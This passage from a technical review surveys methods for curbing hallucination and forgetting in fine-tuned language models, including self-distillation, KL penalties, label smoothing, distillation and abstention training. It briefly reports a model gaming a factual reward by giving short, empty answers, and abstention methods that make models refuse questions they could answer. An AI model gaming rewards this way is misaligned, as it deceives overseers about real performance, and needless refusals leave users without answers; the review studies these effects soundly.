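| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
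| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | – |

Self-distillation cut errors on held-out known facts from 22 in 100 to about 9, while lowering accuracy on the new facts by only 1.2 points. LoRA, the best of the older methods, left about 17 errors in 100. Strengthening the older penalties did not match self-distillation. At a much higher strength, EWC raised accuracy on held-out known facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. At the highest weight decay, training failed completely.

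Kaplan and colleagues report that self-distillation reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, measuring each run against the 93% peak. Compared with the control run without new facts, standard fine-tuning lost 17.8 points and self-distillation lost 5.0. Self-distillation has a large advantage over the weight penalties by either measure.

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, behaved similarly. They retained 85 to 86% of held-out known facts after standard fine-tuning, about 95% after self-distillation, and 95 to 97% after training on known facts alone. Self-distillation had a larger benefit for maybe-known facts, where it prevented about 90% of the 18- to 19-point loss caused by standard fine-tuning.

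Updating only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to teach a format or a style without teaching facts. The small model trained this way learned to answer in the right form, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts, but learned almost none of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, caused nearly the same amount of forgetting as standard fine-tuning. Training smaller parts of the network gave results between these two. In general, the more new facts a setup learned, the more old ones it lost.

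It is unclear whether the attention-only method works in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that in these models, updating the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, and training must be restricted to a single matrix within it. In their figures for the small model, updating the whole block works as well as updating any single matrix.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Fine-tuning data rarely consists of single facts in question form. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also trained the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with replies, some of which contain facts. They tested for forgetting with 229 questions that the model had answered reliably beforehand. They measured how well it followed instructions by having another model compare its replies to 200 instructions with reference replies. The table gives their accuracy figures converted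 into numbers of questions.

| | Replies preferred to the reference, epoch 4 | Known facts right out of 229, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 188 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 182 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 195 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 197 |

The results point in the same direction as those of the main experiment, but the samples are small. Self-distillation led in instruction following by about four replies out of 200, and the unmodified model's score varied by two points between repeated measurements. The 13-fact advantage over standard fine-tuning is more substantial.

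After its third epoch, the model trained with standard fine-tuning got 199 facts right, more than either alternative did at any point. Kaplan and colleagues selected the fourth epoch for its instruction-following score, but by then the model got only about 184 right. Early stopping remains a serious competitor to self-distillation if the developer monitors known facts as well as instruction following during training.

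### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. Training on unknown facts might teach the model a general habit of guessing. New facts might replace old ones because the network has limited capacity. Or new facts might interfere mainly with old facts whose subjects have similar representations.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model the countries of places that do not exist. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In both cases the answers were real countries chosen at random, and the model learned all of them. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points with a million invented names, but by at most 4 with a million identifiers. Replacing the country names with invented ones or random codes made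 little difference.

They then built two intermediate kinds of name by swapping one or two pieces of an invented name for pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting increased with this similarity.

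| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Limited capacity cannot easily explain this, since a million identifiers presumably need about as much space as a million names. The evidence against a habit of guessing is weaker. The prefix "Loc_" is an easy cue, so a model could learn to guess a country whenever it appears and still treat ordinary questions as before. Names with some identifier pieces would be a weaker cue, which could produce the same gradual pattern. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the habit explanation because unknown facts also raised errors on unrelated types of question. Both explanations may be partly right.

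### Why similar subjects interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a key k_x, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. A matrix W stores the facts, and the score of answer y for subject x is

$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}W k_x$$

One training step on a new fact, with subject x_new and answer a, changes W by η(u_a − ū)k_new^⊤, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The resulting change in the score of answer y for an old subject is

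$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first product depends on the answers. The second measures how similar the two subjects' keys are, so a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to that similarity.

The following numbers are invented. Let each key have two entries and a length of one:

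- Milan: (1, 0)
- Bergadena: (0.8, 0.6)
- Loc_fcfb46ee: (0.1, 0.995)

Suppose Italy's score for Milan is 2.0 higher than Greece's, and that one step of training on "Bergadena is in Greece" moves Bergadena's scores by 0.5 in favour of Greece. The overlap between Milan and Bergadena is 0.8, so Italy's lead for Milan shrinks by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Six steps, on Bergadena or on similar names, shrink it by 2.4, and the model then places Milan in Greece. The identifier's overlap with Milan is only 0.1, so six steps on it shrink the lead by 0.3, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

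In the experiment the new places belonged to many countries, so the pushes partly cancelled. What remains is a random disturbance that grows with the number of new facts, N, and their average squared overlap with the old fact. Kaplan and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\Pr[\text{forget}]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{N\,\overline{\rho^2}/d}}\right)$$

where m is the right answer's original lead, ρ is the overlap, d is the number of entries in a key, and g is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead are therefore the easiest to lose, which fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts. With the invented overlaps above, it would take 64 times as many identifiers as names to cause the same disturbance.

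However, the approximation does not fit the measured similarities. N times the squared overlap is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, but cannot exceed 10,000 for 10,000 invented names. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, yet the drop was at most 4 points with identifiers and 10.3 points with names. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict which condition causes more forgetting, but here it predicts the wrong order. The measured similarity may be a poor measure of the overlap in the formula. For instance, if all representations in the model share a large common component, a similarity of 0.45 could mean almost no relevant overlap.

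### Output penalties and weight penalties

The toy example also shows why a penalty on weights is imprecise. The keys for Bergadena and the identifier have the same length, so a training step on either changes the weights by the same amount. An L2 penalty treats the two changes alike, although the one for Bergadena does eight times as much damage to Milan. It can protect Milan only by restraining all learning, including harmless learning. EWC does distinguish between weights, but in the experiment it showed the same trade-off between protecting old facts and learning new ones.

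A KL penalty acts on the answers' probabilities, where the interference appears. It covers only the training examples, which do not include Milan. But suppose they include Turin, and that Turin's key resembles Milan's. Training on Bergadena then shifts Turin's probabilities towards Greece as well, the penalty counteracts that shift, and the correction carries over to Milan. Kaplan and colleagues argue more generally that held-out subjects benefit because they share the training subjects' geometry.

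In tests with 10,000 invented names, an L2 penalty matched to self-distillation in strength left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as standard fine-tuning. A KL penalty on the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, while a penalty on 76 random tokens left it at about 10. Preserving the probabilities of plausible rival answers was evidently enough to reduce forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues did not test label smoothing, which does not use a teacher to identify plausible rivals.

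### What the result covers

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their result does not cover facts the model never learned, such as the missing birthdays in the theorems. The experiments also did not reward the model for abstaining.

None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and none used intermediate reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgotten facts may still have been in the weights but harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts of that kind, so a reasoning model might show less forgetting in practice.

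Training only on well-known facts was the safest choice in the table, but it lowered the small model's accuracy on weakly known questions, a loss that developers would miss if they checked only the best-known facts. The model originally answered about 15 to 17% of weakly known questions correctly. After training on highly known facts alone, it answered 4 to 5% correctly, compared with about 14% after standard fine-tuning and 13% after self-distillation.

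### The KL penalty in preference training

Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually includes a KL penalty too. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen earlier version, and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

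$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The penalty limits how far the reward can move the model, but the reward determines whether the model moves towards the truth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the earlier model gives a true answer 60% of the time and a more impressive false answer 40% of the time, and that the reward for the false answer is 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the exponential multiplies the false answer's relative weight by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its probability to 83%. With β at 1, its probability rises only to 42%. If the reward favoured the true answer by the same margin, a β of 0.05 would raise that answer's probability to 92%.

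In an early test, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion weights on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then applied one of two preference-training methods, with the KL penalty's weight, β, set to 0.05 for one and 0.1 for the other. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by 25% on average. Most of the fall came in the first step, which had no KL penalty. The second step used the resulting model as its reference, so the penalty kept the models close to a version that was already less truthful. The experiment had no run at β = 0, so it is unclear whether the penalty prevented a further decline.

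*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) confirms the importance of the reward in experiments that trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards and a KL penalty. Rewarding general answer quality, as scored by another model, raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Rewarding an answer only if nothing in it contradicted documents from the web lowered the share from 61.9% to 37.5%. With this factual reward, a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.001 let the model collect rewards by giving short, empty answers, while a weight of 0.003 kept its answers informative.

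Reinforcement learning may need less protection against forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used both methods to train Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and left the other tasks almost unchanged. Setting the KL penalty coefficient β to zero instead of 0.05 made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The benefit came mainly from training on answers the model had just written. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch.

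This does not necessarily conflict with the success of self-distillation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move from the original on the new task, measured by KL divergence, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions that stay close. If so, an explicit penalty adds little in reinforcement learning and much more in supervised fine-tuning. However, the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their other tasks covered mathematics, safety and instruction following, so the results provide little evidence about false statements of fact.

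Training can also reinforce falsehoods in a model's own answers. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied six models that reason before answering and are rewarded only for the final answer. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then answers the question correctly, the reward reinforces the whole text, including the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal turned such statements into multiple-choice questions and checked how often the model chose the falsehood before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for falsehoods from questions outside the training set. On the dataset where they checked, falsehoods the model had retracted were reinforced about as much as the others.

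Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 barely helped. On questions about a collection of stories and articles, it reduced the average rise from 5.7 points to 5.1, and for one of the six models the rise was slightly larger with the penalty. Atmakuru and Goyal tested only this strength. A stronger penalty might prevent more of the memorisation, but it would also limit what the model is meant to learn from the reward.

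## Experiments with softened training targets

Ordinary training rewards a model for putting all its probability on one token, even where several continuations are reasonable or the training text is wrong. Softened targets are meant to curb this overconfidence by giving some of the probability to other tokens. Label smoothing, introduced in the first section, spreads that share evenly. Knowledge distillation instead trains the model to copy the probabilities of another model, called the teacher. The self-distillation in the previous section also copied probabilities, but to protect old facts.

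Less overconfidence can mean better calibration, fewer false statements or more abstention. Most of the experiments measure only calibration and accuracy.

### Label smoothing step by step

With K options and a smoothing rate α, the target for option k is

$$q_k=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where y_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With five options and a rate of 0.1, the correct option's target is 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92, and each of the others has a target of 0.02. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these targets, so raising the correct option from 92% to 99% now increases the loss.

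Suppose a model given ordinary training assigns 70% to a wrong option and 30% to the right one. If smoothing changes these probabilities by the same formula, they become 65% and 29%, and the other three options get 2% each. A program that picks the most likely option still gives the wrong answer. A program that samples from the probabilities is wrong 71% of the time instead of 70%, because the other three options are also wrong.

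The lower confidence helps only if something acts on it, such as a rule that withholds answers below 68% confidence. That rule would let the original answer through and stop the smoothed one. But raising the threshold to about 73% would stop the original answer as well, since smoothing turns a confidence of 73.3% into 68% (0.9 × 0.733 + 0.02 = 0.68). In this idealised case, smoothing lowers all high confidences by the same formula, so it doesn't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

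### Calibration gains in fine-tuned models

Pretrained models are usually well calibrated, but later training makes them overconfident, according to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that confidence based on token probabilities often rises during fine-tuning while answer quality falls.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tested label smoothing as a remedy in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned three open models on three public instruction datasets, both without smoothing and with a smoothing rate of 0.1. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after training on Tulu 3, one of these datasets. Calibration error is in percentage points.

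| Model (billions of weights) | Accuracy, without → with smoothing | Calibration error, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 60.0% → 60.3% | 9.6 → 2.8 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 65.1% → 64.6% | 5.0 → 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 (2) | 53.3% → 53.1% | 34.1 → 2.0 |

Across three tests, calibration error fell in all 27 combinations of model, training set and test, while accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. The difference between calibration and correctness is clearest in Gemma 2, whose confidence went from badly misleading to nearly accurate even though it still got 47% of the questions wrong. The exam has no option to abstain, so these results do not measure abstention.

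### Why large vocabularies reduce the benefit

In the Llama 3 family, Huang and colleagues found that smoothing helped the model with 8 billion weights much more than those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Their explanation concerns the last layer, which turns a list of D numbers (D is the hidden size) into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The size of the weights and inputs limits how far one score can rise above the rest, to roughly ρ√D for some constant ρ. With a vocabulary of V tokens, their bound implies that no token can have a probability above about

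$$p_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest possible gap is 12. The highest possible confidence is then 84% with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but only 39% with 256,000. Doubling the hidden size widens the gap to about 17 and raises the maximum confidence for the larger vocabulary to 99%. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very overconfident. Smoothing has little to correct in such a model, and it cannot fix underconfidence because it pulls probabilities towards an even spread.

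The proposed remedy is to let the model become more confident, so that smoothing can make a difference. Dividing all the scores by a temperature below 1 allows this by widening the gaps between them. Huang and colleagues attribute a similar effect to soft-capping, a feature of Gemma 2 that compresses large scores, because smoothing helped Gemma 2 much more than the original Gemma. This explanation is doubtful because compressing the scores narrows the gaps, which should lower the limit on confidence, and because the two generations of Gemma also differ in other ways.

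Smoothing also uses a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large, because the loss depends on the score of every token. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that cut peak memory from 16,000 to 1,164 megabytes in one test.

### Familiar facts and unfamiliar languages

Overconfidence depends partly on what the model knew before fine-tuning. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort training questions into known and unknown, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on different mixtures of the two. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew. Accuracy and confidence rose together on unknown questions, but on known questions accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising.

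Gekhman and colleagues showed that removing unknown facts from the fine-tuning data helps a model retain the facts it already knows. But this filtering leaves in the examples that most inflate the model's confidence.

Wang and colleagues therefore smooth only the known examples. They treat an example as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, which they update during training. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this cut the calibration error from 11.2 points to 2.5. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%, a difference of four questions out of 500. The fine-tuned model was less well calibrated on unrelated subjects such as psychology, where the method lowered the error only from 23.4 points to 14.8.

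Softening the targets for every example reduced accuracy, and further tests showed that the drop came from examples whose answers the model did not already know. A softened target pushes the model less strongly towards an answer it has yet to learn.

Results from a mathematics model in *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) suggest a different choice of what to soften. The researchers added a penalty that pulls the probabilities at every token towards an even spread, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 47.5% to 45.9%. When they applied the penalty only to the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain, accuracy was 47.9%. They argue that the tokens a model is sure of are often names and numbers, where softening damages factual knowledge. The method discussed earlier softens what the model already knows, while this one leaves it alone. However, the earlier method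 was designed to improve calibration, and this one to keep a model's reasoning varied.

Fine-tuning can also inflate confidence in languages that the training data barely covers. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of exams, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. In Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Averaged over the 42 languages, fine-tuning on the OpenHermes dataset raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2%, but also raised its calibration error from 5.1 to 31.7 points. Fine-tuning with label smoothing gave an accuracy of 37.0% and a calibration error of 4.4 points.

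The benefit was less consistent on the harder exam, which offers up to ten options and covers 29 languages. For Llama 3.1 trained on OpenHermes, smoothing lowered calibration error there only from 15.9 to 15.3 points. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 35.0% in the same comparison, but no other pair of runs shows a gain close to that size, so this is weak evidence that smoothing improves accuracy.

### Lower confidence as a signal to abstain

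A model does not fit all its examples equally well, so the idealised calculation above can be too favourable to smoothing. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it made image classifiers worse at identifying their own errors. They calculated how smoothing changes the gradient on the score of the model's top answer:

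$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

P_error is the probability that the top answer is wrong. When the whole expression is positive, training pushes the score down. With five options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the expression equals 0.08 if the top answer is certainly right and −0.02 if it is certainly wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more in right answers than in wrong ones, which makes the two harder to separate.

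In one test, Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 photographs with about 51,000 sketches, a kind of image the classifiers had not seen in training. For each classifier, they kept only the most confident tenth of its answers, or 9,088. Without smoothing, 168 of these were wrong, compared with 470 at a smoothing rate of 0.1 and 905 at a rate of 0.3. But smoothing improved accuracy over the full set of images, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have chosen a model whose confident answers were less reliable.

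Xia and colleagues largely restored the classifiers' ability to reject errors by replacing the top probability with the top score divided by a measure of the overall size of all the scores. The method needs no retraining, but it requires access to the raw scores.

Their main experiments used images, so the effect may differ in language models. The language-model studies above focus mainly on accuracy and average calibration, which cannot rule out the effect. A simple test is still missing. Researchers could set an abstention threshold for each model so that both answer the same share of questions, then count each model's remaining wrong answers.

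### Smoothed knowledge distillation

Label smoothing treats all wrong tokens alike. After "The student did well in", it gives "maths" no more probability than "banana" if the training text happened to say "physics". A teacher model can give most of the spare probability to plausible words. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether such targets reduce faithfulness hallucination. Their loss is

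$$L=\mathrm{CE}(y,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{teacher}},p)$$

where p is the output of the model in training, called the student, y is the token in the training text, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. Here α is the weight of the teacher's targets, not a smoothing rate. At α = 10, the combined target is one part training text to ten parts teacher.

The experiments paired a smaller student model with a larger teacher from the same family: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. The students trained on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM. One program scored factual consistency, or whether the article supports the summary. Another estimated a "factual rate" from how much the student attended to the article while writing.

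The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the largest teacher weight for each student. All scores are percentages, and ± gives the standard deviation.

| Student and articles | Factual consistency, ordinary → distilled | Factual rate, ordinary → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 ± 1.2 → 87.7 ± 0.4 | 94.8 ± 1.3 → 93.9 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 73.8 ± 1.7 → 76.2 ± 1.5 | 91.2 ± 3.2 → 89.7 ± 1.5 |
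| Llama 3.1, CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 ± 0.5 → 93.8 ± 0.2 | 80.7 ± 2.2 → 78.0 ± 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1, XSUM | 79.2 ± 1.3 → 80.9 ± 0.1 | 59.1 ± 1.4 → 59.6 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 ± 0.9 → 92.5 ± 1.0 | 89.5 ± 0.7 → 90.2 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, XSUM | 76.0 ± 0.9 → 77.6 ± 0.5 | 71.6 ± 2.2 → 73.6 ± 1.9 |

Factual consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but the factual rate fell in three. Many of the changes are no larger than the spreads between runs. Those runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the spreads reflect sensitivity to those settings rather than chance variation between identical runs.

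An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows how hard faithfulness is to judge. Given an article about a rugby player joining Sale Sharks, the ordinary student wrote a history of the club that wasn't in the article. The distilled student stayed close to the article, copying some sentences almost word for word, but added that the player had signed a two-year contract. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement. The supplied text doesn't mention the contract's length, so the addition is a faithfulness hallucination by the definition used here.

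### Softer targets or a better teacher

Each teacher was larger than its student, so the gains may come from the teacher's greater ability rather than the softness of its targets. The Llama 2 student was trained on text its teacher generated, which could also explain its gains.

Soft targets can carry knowledge. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a small teacher network memorised random labels, which no student could work out by reasoning. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for some examples got about 50% of the held-out labels right, compared with about 30% for a student trained without the teacher.

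Softened targets can carry errors too. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, compared right and wrong answers written by a small Qwen3 student. On one set of difficult knowledge questions, the distillation loss favoured the wrong answer for 66% of prompts, even with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, came closer to separating the effect of soft targets from the effect of knowledge. They took a 1-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more, either normally or with half the weight in the loss given to matching a teacher's probabilities. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student's score rose from 40.4% to 57.8% on school mathematics problems and from 43.6% to 49.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice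 exam. But its score fell from 56.7% to 53.9% on TriviaQA, where it had to recall the answer itself, so a multiple-choice exam alone would not have shown the decline.

The likely reason is that the teacher was least certain about the facts the student still had to learn. When this stage began, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and only 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 10%, the combined target for that answer is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%, so the student gets a much weaker push towards it than in ordinary training.

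He and colleagues then used the teacher only for the fifth of tokens where it was most certain. This recovered only a little of the lost recall. The average on three recall tests was 30.3% after ordinary training, 29.0% after distillation on every token and 29.3% with the selective method. In a further run, they trained on the same teacher's single most likely token instead of its probabilities. Recall rose to 30.6%, while the average reasoning score fell by 6.4 points. In this comparison, soft targets helped reasoning and slightly hurt factual recall.

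The result depends on the stage of training. When He and colleagues trained student models from scratch, moderate distillation improved recall as well as reasoning. The result also concerns facts recalled from memory, so it does not contradict the small gains Nguyen and colleagues found in summaries, where the supplied article contains the facts.

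## Experiments that train models to say they do not know

Developers can train a model to abstain or reject the question when it lacks the answer, instead of softening the targets. This can reduce errors even about facts the model never learned. The main risk is that the model also stops answering questions it could get right.

### Trick questions

Fine-tuning on trick questions is the simpler method that some surveys call adversarial training. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for this called FalseQA. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, such as when Zuckerberg started Google, and explained what was wrong with each. They also wrote a version of each question with a true premise, changing as little as possible, so that a model could not spot the trick questions by style alone.

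Hu and colleagues asked MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights, which Chinese classic it liked best, Faustus or Hamlet. It chose Faustus, although it answered "No" when asked whether the two were Chinese classics. After training, it replied that both are European classics. Hu and colleagues conclude that models already have the knowledge to reject questions with false premises and only need training to use it. Another of their examples doesn't fit this conclusion. Before training, MACAW answered yes when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and also when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

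The training taught MACAW to label each question as tricky or true before replying. After training on 1,187 pairs of questions, it labelled 87.1% of new questions correctly. However, it also labelled 12.6% of ordinary questions from another dataset as tricky, and the word overlap between its answers on that dataset and the reference answers fell from 55.0% to 32.3%. Mixing some ordinary questions into the training reduced the false alarms to 1.4% and raised the overlap to 49.1%, while accuracy on FalseQA fell by only 0.4 points.

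The test questions came from the same annotators and covered the same types of false premise as the training questions, so these results do not show whether the skill transfers to new types.

### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary questions instead of trick questions and marked the ones the model got wrong as uncertain.

1. The model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.
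2. The researchers keep the correct answer to every question and add a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" in the certain set and "I am unsure" in the uncertain set.
3. They fine-tune the model on both sets with the ordinary loss.
4. At test time, the model answers a question and then indicates whether it is sure. A program can withhold the unsure answers.

The model still learns new facts from the uncertain examples, and Gekhman and colleagues later found that this can damage its existing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which probably limited the damage.

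The R-Tuning paper tested three early open models with 3 to 13 billion weights on familiar and unfamiliar subjects from two datasets. It scored them by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the margins varied widely. On familiar exam subjects, the largest model scored 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. The middle model did worse with R-Tuning on unfamiliar subjects in the other dataset, scoring 74.6% compared with 78.1%.

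A variant of R-Tuning has the model answer each training question ten times, then marks the half with the most disagreement between answers as uncertain. In all 12 comparisons, this variant scored higher than an ordinary fine-tuned model that answered each question ten times at test time and used the agreement between its answers as its confidence. A model can therefore learn to signal when its answers are unstable, without having to answer repeatedly at test time.

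R-Tuning also taught models to refuse kinds of trick question that were not in its training data. On three sets of unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises and invented concepts, the trained models refused 87 to 99% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models refused 1 to 35% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. But every question in these sets was unanswerable, so a model that refused anything unusual would have scored just as well.

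### CASAL

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed a method called CASAL that trains on a model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, instead of on written replies. They first ask the model each question ten times. They label a question as known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and discard the remaining questions.

They then record the activations a(x) at one layer, at the last token of each question, before the model has started to answer. The difference between the average for unknown questions, ā_u, and the average for known ones, ā_k, gives a direction that separates the two groups. Each question gets a target further along its own group's side:

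$$t_u(x)=a(x)+\alpha(\bar a_u-\bar a_k),\qquad t_k(x)=a(x)+\alpha(\bar a_k-\bar a_u)$$

Suppose known questions average 2 along this direction, unknown ones average −1, and the strength α is 1. An unknown question at 0 gets a target of −3, and a known question at 1 gets a target of 4.

Earlier methods added such shifts each time the model answered, which is called activation steering. CASAL instead trains part of the chosen layer to produce the shifted values itself. If â(x) is that layer's output during training, the loss is

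$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\|t_u(x)-\hat a(x)\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\|t_k(x)-\hat a(x)\|^2$$

The trained weights then replace the original ones, and the model needs no steering when it answers.

This loss has no term for the words "I don't know". The method appears to strengthen an existing tendency to abstain, since Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about half of the unknown TriviaQA questions before training. It might do little for a model that never abstains.

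The table shows this model's results on test questions before and after training. The last two columns can overlap because a reply that hedges and then gives the right answer counts in both.

| Test questions | Unknown: answered anyway | Known: answered correctly | Known: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.7% → 32.4% | 95.8% → 90.1% | 7.9% → 11.7% |
| PopQA | 74.4% → 23.4% | 91.1% → 84.3% | 18.2% → 19.1% |
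| EntityQA, after training on TriviaQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 95.8% | 12.9% → 13.8% |

Yang and colleagues summarise the reduction in hallucination as about 30 to 40%, but in the table it ranges from 18 to 51 percentage points. The EntityQA row may contain an error, because its starting figures in the first two columns are identical to those for TriviaQA, and elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy on known EntityQA questions as 88.6%.

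Whether CASAL is worth using depends on how many questions the model can already answer. Of the questions that Yang and colleagues sorted as known or unknown, Llama knew about 26% in PopQA and 73% in TriviaQA's web section. With those proportions, CASAL would prevent about 375 unsupported answers per 1,000 PopQA questions and lose about 18 correct ones. On TriviaQA it would prevent about 49 and lose about 42, which is a poor trade unless a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a correct one does good.

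Standard fine-tuning on the same known and unknown questions achieved similar reductions, to 35.4% on TriviaQA and 24.0% on PopQA. CASAL's clearer advantage is that it needs fewer training examples, with 640 giving results as good as the standard methods achieved with 12,800. It also led to fewer refusals of known TriviaQA questions (11.7%, compared with 15 to 18% for the standard methods). But in a model that answers questions about pictures of food, refusals of known questions rose from 13.9% to 25.4%.

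The scoring is crude. A reply to an unknown question counts as an abstention if it contains a phrase such as "do not have information", whatever comes next. One reply used that phrase about Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, then described a duke who lived from 1868 to 1926, whereas the nineteenth-century duke of that name lived from 1814 to 1896. A correct guess on an unknown question counts as a hallucination. The tests also covered only short answers and did not include reasoning models.

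### Rewarding abstentions and errors differently

Reinforcement learning can make the cost of a wrong answer part of training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give a right answer a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

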